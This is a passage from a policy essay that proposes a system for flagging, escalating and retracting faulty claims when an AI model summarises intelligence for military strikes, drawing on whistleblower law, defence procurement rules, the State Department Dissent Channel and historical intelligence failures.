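Under SB 53 she would have trouble showing a "specific and substantial danger", because all she knows is that nobody has measured it. The engineers who wanted pictures of *Columbia*'s wing were in much the same position. She would also have trouble showing a violation, because the Act forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk but exempts those that were reasonable and made in good faith, as her company's were in March. She could still use the internal channel if she honestly believed that the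 error created such a danger, and a sensible company would not dispute her use of it. But she might reasonably conclude that a whistleblower hotline is the wrong place to report her own team's mistake.

The rules for incident reports are a little more helpful. SB 53 allows a developer to amend an earlier report when it learns more, but does not require it to. Under Europe's stricter code of practice, signatories agree to send updates at least every four weeks until they have resolved a serious incident. The whistleblower directive lets people who report by telephone or in person check and correct the written record of what they said. In each case the correction goes to whoever received the original report, but none of these rules requires the recipient to find the people who have since relied on that report.

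They are also mostly too slow for a decision due the same day. The 24-hour rule in SB 53 is the fastest, and it applies only once an incident has happened and lives are at risk. A seven-day acknowledgement would not have helped the officer who telephoned Naples on the afternoon of the Belgrade bombing. These are maximum times, and a conscientious compliance officer might answer a hotline within the hour. But the laws do not require anyone to be on duty, and an anonymous report takes longer to check because nobody can ask the reporter in person what he meant.

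In the Hugging Face case, ordinary contact between people who knew the facts did more than any formal channel to identify the attacker. Hugging Face had announced the attack four days earlier without knowing who was behind it, and the two companies found out when one asked the other to cancel some credentials.

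## How an AI developer could build a route for doubts and retractions

A developer whose model summarises intelligence for an army cannot rely on a chance exchange like the one between OpenAI and Hugging Face, because a commander may act on a faulty summary within hours. An eight-part route for doubts and retractions would address most of the failures in the earlier cases.

| Part | What it does | Failure it answers |
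|---|---|---|
| Distribution log | Records which people and documents received each claim | Nobody could list the papers that relied on Curveball |
| Caveat fields | Keep dates and source counts as data, outside the model's prose | Models often restate hedged findings as facts |
| Recall | Marks every logged use of a claim | Defense HUMINT left the fabricator's report unmarked |
| Named recipient with stop authority | Puts one person on duty who can order a pause | The Belgrade doubt depended on one man being at his desk in Naples |
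| Acknowledgement deadline | Sends the message to a deputy if the recipient does not confirm it in time | Two CIA officials still disagree about whether one warned the other |
| Bypass channel | Lets a sender go round his superiors | Siman-Tov's superior forwarded neither of his memoranda |
| Prepared cancellation | Leaves only the details to fill in | Hawaii had no correction template |
| Drills | Give staff practice in withdrawing a claim | Hawaii's staff had practised only raising the alarm |

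### Keeping the date attached

An analyst who reports rockets in a warehouse would fill in a record instead of writing a paragraph. The record contains a claim number, the claim, the number of independent sources, the dates when the rockets were last seen and the claim was last verified, the name of the person responsible, and a status of *current*, *disputed* or *retracted*. The model writes its summary and puts the claim number after each sentence. Ordinary software, rather than the model, then looks up the number and prints the dates, source count and status beside the sentence, so the model cannot drop the date.

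The software looks up the record whenever someone opens a summary, so a change of status shows up in every summary at once, without anyone correcting each copy by hand.

This arrangement has weak points. The model may attach the wrong claim number to a sentence. Software can reject a sentence with no number but can't easily check whether a number is right, so somebody has to compare a sample of sentences with the records. A sentence that draws on two claims should show the older date, so that lorries seen in May don't make a March report of rockets look recent. Some caveats, such as an analyst's remark that a source has contradicted himself, don't fit into a field, and the software should reproduce them word for word. If a captain pastes a sentence into a slide, the slide will not update, but he may also paste the claim number, which would let the next reader look up the claim.

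The "last verified" field also needs a strict definition. Its date should change only when somebody compares the claim with fresh evidence, such as a recent satellite picture. Copying an old record into a new database, as the Pentagon has been doing with its targets, should not change the date. Without this rule, a circular check, like the one on the Belgrade coordinates, would give a record a new date that makes it look more reliable than it is.

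### Doubting a claim and withdrawing it

Only the person responsible for a claim, or their successor, should be able to retract it. But anyone who uses the claim should be able to mark it as disputed and explain why in a sentence. The officer who suspected the Belgrade address could have done this on 4 May, and the mark would have stayed on the folder while he was away on his course.

A disputed claim goes to its owner to settle. If an action that rests on the claim is due soon, the doubt also goes to a duty officer with the authority to stop the action. The officer, who need not agree with the doubt, must judge whether it could be right, how much harm would follow if it were, and whether anyone can settle it in the time left. This route requires much less of the doubter than NASA required of the engineers who wanted pictures of *Columbia*'s wing.

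### What hospitals learned about alerts

Hospitals have the same problem when a scan shows something alarming and the doctor who ordered it is elsewhere. *Timely Follow-up of Abnormal Diagnostic Imaging Test Results in an Outpatient Setting* (Hardeep Singh and colleagues, 2009) tracked 1,196 electronic alerts about abnormal scans at an American veterans' hospital. It checked whether a clinician had opened each alert within two weeks and whether anyone had acted on it within four weeks, for example by ordering another test.

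Clinicians left 18 percent of the alerts unopened, and 7.7 percent of the patients had no timely follow-up. When the system alerted two clinicians instead of one, the odds of a missed follow-up were about twice as high. Each clinician may have assumed the other was handling it. But the study did not assign alerts at random, and patients with two clinicians presumably already had more divided care, which could explain part of the difference. When the radiologist also spoke to the clinician, the odds of a missed follow-up were about an eighth as high.

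Opening the alert made little difference to whether clinicians followed up. Follow-up was missing for 7.3 percent of the opened alerts and 9.7 percent of the unopened ones, a gap that could be due to chance. Some clinicians evidently learned of the result another way, and some read the alert but did not follow up.

This suggests that a developer should give each doubt one owner at a time. Other people can receive copies, clearly labelled as copies. If the owner does not acknowledge the message by the deadline, the doubt passes to a deputy, who becomes its owner. If the doubt is urgent, the sender should also telephone. Because a click proves little, the owner should acknowledge a doubt by stating which claim it concerns and what they will do.

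### Up to the developer's board

A board of directors may meet only a few times a year, so urgent doubts must go first to an executive on duty who can pause a model at any hour. This executive must come from outside the team that built the product. Directors would get a copy of each serious doubt and of the executive's decision. The executive could pause a model alone, but would need a second person's agreement to restart it. Doubts about the executive's own conduct would go to a named director.

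California's SB 53 has a related requirement for reports of catastrophic danger, but with monthly updates. The US State Department has run the longest test of a bypass channel. In November 1971, during the Vietnam War, it issued instructions for diplomats who wanted to dissent from policy. The Open Forum, an association of younger officers, objected that nobody had to act on the dissents. In April 1972 the department created the formal Dissent Channel and made one office, the Policy Planning Staff, responsible for answering dissents. This account comes from *The State Department Dissent Channel*, by Berndt, a historian at the department, and Holzer, who used to oversee the channel.

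The rules in the State Department's *Dissent Channel* (1998) resemble several parts of the route:

- An employee needs nobody's clearance to send a message, and an ambassador must transmit it promptly even if he disagrees.
- The Policy Planning Staff immediately copies it to the Secretary of State and four other named officials.
- Its director acknowledges the message within two working days and normally sends a substantive reply within 30 to 60 working days.
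- Supervisors may not hold a dissent against its author in performance reviews, and anyone who retaliates faces disciplinary action.

A timetable of sixty working days, or twelve weeks, would be useless for a strike. In July 2021 diplomats used the channel to warn that the government in Kabul could fall and to urge an earlier withdrawal, according to The American Conservative's *Blinken's Breach of Faith*. Kabul fell in mid-August, before twelve weeks had passed. The rules also exclude contractors and reserve the channel for policy disagreements that people cannot communicate in full and on time by ordinary means. An engineer who finds a bug should not have to show first that the normal channels have failed her.

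Diplomats have used the channel sparingly. Berndt and Holzer count an average of almost nine messages a year from 1972 to 2017, with a record of 33 in 1977. The Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Dissent in the Foreign Service* counts 28 for 1977 and reports that the number later fell to five in a year under President Ronald Reagan, when many officers said they were afraid to use the channel. Their impression of the people in charge apparently influenced them more than the written protection did.

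It is hard to establish whether the messages change anything. Berndt and Holzer say the messages prompt policy reviews or shift timetables, but recent ones are classified and Holzer helped run the channel. The Project On Government Oversight's *Stifling Dissent* examined such channels in six agencies and found few public success stories and many employees who feared retaliation. It distinguishes channels that only report a dissent from those that resolve it. The State Department promises dissenters a reply, which is more than most people in the earlier cases got, but it does not promise to delay the decision while they wait.

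A section of the State Department's manual dated January 2026 still mentions the channel, but AlterNet's *US diplomatic capacity is being 'decimated from within' as morale plummets* (2025) relays a *New York Times* report that orientation courses no longer tell new employees about it. Staff of USAID, the American foreign aid agency, had used the channel to object to their agency's dismantling. Their cable led to inquiries from Congress, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2026), which also quotes a signatory's complaint that the Secretary of State had publicly denied the cable existed. Jeremy Lewin, the director of policy planning who left in October 2026, had taken part in dismantling USAID, according to International Business Times UK's *Trump's State Department Hit by Exodus of Six Senior Officials Since October* (2026). Anyone who used the channel to criticise the cuts while he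 held the post would have been writing to one of the people responsible for them. A developer can avoid this by choosing a recipient who did not make the disputed decisions.

An outsider could also monitor the route. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for independent evaluators to work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to this, and OpenAI promised to match the commitment. An embedded evaluator with access to the log might notice that a doubt has gone unanswered for a week. To act on it, the evaluator would also need either the authority to order a stop or a direct line to the board. A promise to let evaluators in doesn't automatically give them any of these.

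### Out to a military customer

The developer knows about the bug but usually doesn't know about the army's strikes. It can pause its own model, but only the army can hold an attack, so the developer must tell the army about the bug. American procurement rules do surprisingly little to ensure that it does.

They do have a system for faulty parts, the Government-Industry Data Exchange Program (GIDEP), which runs a shared database of defective and counterfeit items. A standard contract clause, the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Reporting Nonconforming Items* (2024), requires contractors to check the database to avoid supplying bad parts. Contractors must also report to GIDEP within 60 days of learning that a "common item", meaning one with several uses, has a major or critical defect. Participants have reported avoiding more than $2.1 billion in costs since the programme began. One success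 described in the Federal Register's *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2019) involved faulty rivets that could have caused military aircraft to fail in flight.

The clause never mentions software, and an AI model would probably fall outside it anyway:

- The duty to report covers items that the contractor purchased for delivery to the government. A developer that supplies its own model has not obviously purchased anything.
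- Officials may not put the clause into contracts for commercial products and services under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's commercial procedures, which would exclude a model on general sale.
- A contractor may not report a defect to GIDEP if it can confirm that the maker has released the item to only one customer. That would exclude a model built specially for one army.

*New FAR Rule Expands Counterfeit Reporting Obligations* (Inside Government Contracts, 2019) points out that, even where the clause applies, contractors report defects to the database but not to the contracting officer, the official in charge of the contract. Only counterfeits are reported to both. Other contractors then have to search the database to find a report. This works tolerably for rivets, which have part numbers and sit in a warehouse for months, but a summary may cause harm within hours.

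Another common clause in defence contracts requires contractors to report cyber incidents within 72 hours. It would not normally cover a model that leaves out dates either, because that is a defect and involves no break-in.

The developer and the army would therefore have to write the duty into their own contract. The army would name a duty officer and a deputy, and both sides would test the telephone numbers every month. The developer would have to report any confirmed defect that could misstate the age, source or status of a claim within an hour, even without evidence of harm. The army would keep its own log of who opened which summary. Any other company that had built the model into its software would have to forward notices within minutes or let the developer call the army directly. Palantir and the Pentagon disagreed about who was looking for old data in Maven, and a contract with these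 terms would at least have exposed the disagreement before the war.

### One morning, with times

In this invented example, an army has used a developer's model on its classified network for twelve days. The contract contains the terms above, but the army still has an older display in which the model itself writes the "last verified" dates.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 9:10 | An engineer at the developer notices that some long test summaries lack the date. |
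| 9:20 | She files a doubt that names the model version. |
| 9:26 | The duty executive acknowledges it and asks a second engineer to repeat the test. |
| 9:50 | The second engineer finds the date missing from 38 of 200 summaries. |
| 9:55 | The executive stops further sales of this version, sends the army the prepared notice and copies it to the board. |
| 10:01 | The army's duty officer calls back on the number in the contract and repeats the version and the dates affected. |
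| 10:10 | The army's log lists 412 summaries, which 61 commanders have opened. Software puts a warning on all of them. |
| 10:15 | Nine of the summaries support strikes due within a day. The duty officer puts those strikes on hold and starts telephoning. |
| 10:45 | Of the 61 commanders, 55 have acknowledged the notice. The other six messages pass to deputies. |
| 11:05 | One general is still out of reach, in an aircraft. His strike, due at 11:40, stays on hold. |
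| 12:30 | Staff have restored the nine dates from the original records. Seven are recent, and two of the targets need new pictures. |

The army puts the strikes on hold 65 minutes after the engineer first noticed the problem and 85 minutes before the first strike is due. Nobody has to repair the model before then, because the dates are still in the records.

Reaching every commander depends mostly on acknowledgements. If each message independently has a 0.95 chance of getting through, all 61 arrive only 4 percent of the time, and a sender without acknowledgements can't know which are missing. If he repeats the message once to everyone who has not confirmed it, the chance that all 61 have it rises to 86 percent. After a second repeat it is over 99 percent. These figures are slightly too high, since a general who is out of contact will miss the repeats too. The duty officer can still hold that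 general's strike, because doing so doesn't require reaching the general.

The log does not cover everyone who read a summary. A colonel may have read one in a colleague's printout, so the army also needs a general announcement that summaries from this version may lack dates. The notice also comes too late for strikes already carried out during the twelve days. The army has to check those targets to find out whether it hit anything that was no longer what the record described.

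### Too many alarms, or too long a wait

If commanders set aside warnings about old target records before the strikes on Iran, as CNN's sources claim, more warnings could make matters worse.

The remedy is to interrupt people less often than the software marks claims. In the example, the software marked 412 summaries, but the duty officer held only nine strikes and made calls only about those. A text search could then remove the warning from the 330 or so summaries that did contain their dates. Army staff should also record what proportion of holds turned up a real error. The holds can be worthwhile even if that proportion is low. If bombing the wrong building is 500 times as bad as an hour's delay, an hour's hold is worth it whenever the chance of that mistake exceeds one in 500.

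After contractors complained about the burden of reporting to GIDEP, the rulemakers narrowed the rule, cutting the expected number of reports from 474,000 to 5,166. They did this partly by exempting purchases of commercial items, although the Federal Register describes most of the items in their own list of successes as commercially available parts. A rule that requires few reports saves everyone time, but it can miss the kind of defect that made the system worthwhile.

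An officer deciding whether to shoot down an incoming missile should see that a claim is disputed, but no software should hold his order. A strike on a fixed building may be able to wait, so the commander requesting it could state the latest time at which it would still be worth carrying out, and why. At Tonkin, having to give a reason might have revealed that the seven o'clock deadline had more to do with an announcement than with the enemy. Any hold on the strike would expire at the stated time, and the authorised decision-maker would then have to decide, knowing about the doubt. The time limit would also prevent someone who simply opposes the war from blocking every strike by repeatedly raising doubts.

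### Forgeries, secrets and lawyers

An enemy who learns how the route works could forge a retraction to protect a real missile site. Digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce, make this harder, as does calling the sender back on a number from the contract. But a signature proves only whose key was used, and a bribed engineer could sign a false notice with a genuine key. The army should therefore let a notice mark a claim or pause an action, but never delete a record. An unconfirmed notice might justify fifteen minutes' delay while the duty officer calls back, but not repeated delays. An enemy who wants the army to bomb a school could also forge a message that lifts a valid hold, so releasing a hold should require at least as much proof as imposing one.

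Secrecy is a more awkward problem, because spies would want to steal a log of who read what about which target. The developer doesn't need to see that log. It can send the army the version number, the dates and a description of the fault, and the army can search its own records without revealing its targets. The army can also keep the names of its sources in a separate file from the claim numbers. Because the army does the search, the developer can't check that it was thorough, and has to rely on the army's report of how many summaries it found and how many readers confirmed the notice.

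Secrecy can protect doubters as well. The State Department keeps dissenters' names and messages confidential, and the American Foreign Service Association's *Speaking Out* describes how critics of the diplomatic service have cited leaked dissent cables as evidence of disloyalty. An AI company could hide an employee's name from her managers while showing her doubt to everyone who relies on the claim, though in a team of three her managers would probably guess who raised it.

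Company lawyers may see a prompt notice as a written admission that the product was defective. They have some reason to worry, because the GIDEP clause protects Defense Department contractors from civil liability when they report counterfeit electronic parts, provided they made a reasonable effort to get the facts right, but not when they report ordinary defects. The developer's contract could state that a notice is not an admission of fault and that withholding one is a breach. This would settle the question between the company and the army, but it could not stop the families of people killed in a strike from suing. The best argument for the lawyers is probably that the log will record when the engineer found the bug, and that a judge would take a harsher view of three weeks' silence than of a clumsy notice sent within the hour.

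### What the route can guarantee

The developer and the army can nearly guarantee delivery and acknowledgement if they staff both ends of the route and test it. They can guarantee a pause more firmly if the software holds a strike whenever it receives no response. A broken line or a sleeping officer then delays the attack, and the army learns of the fault when a commander complains about the delay.

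A route for doubts cannot guarantee that anyone will believe them. Arnold Aldrich launched *Challenger* despite a direct warning about ice. A correction works better when it offers another explanation, as in the warehouse-fire experiment. A commander who is told only that a date is missing has little reason to reconsider. He would have more if he also learned that nobody had checked the building since 2013 and that a recent picture showed a football pitch.

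If he orders the strike despite the doubt, he may have good reason, since many doubts are wrong. The log will at least show what he knew when he decided.
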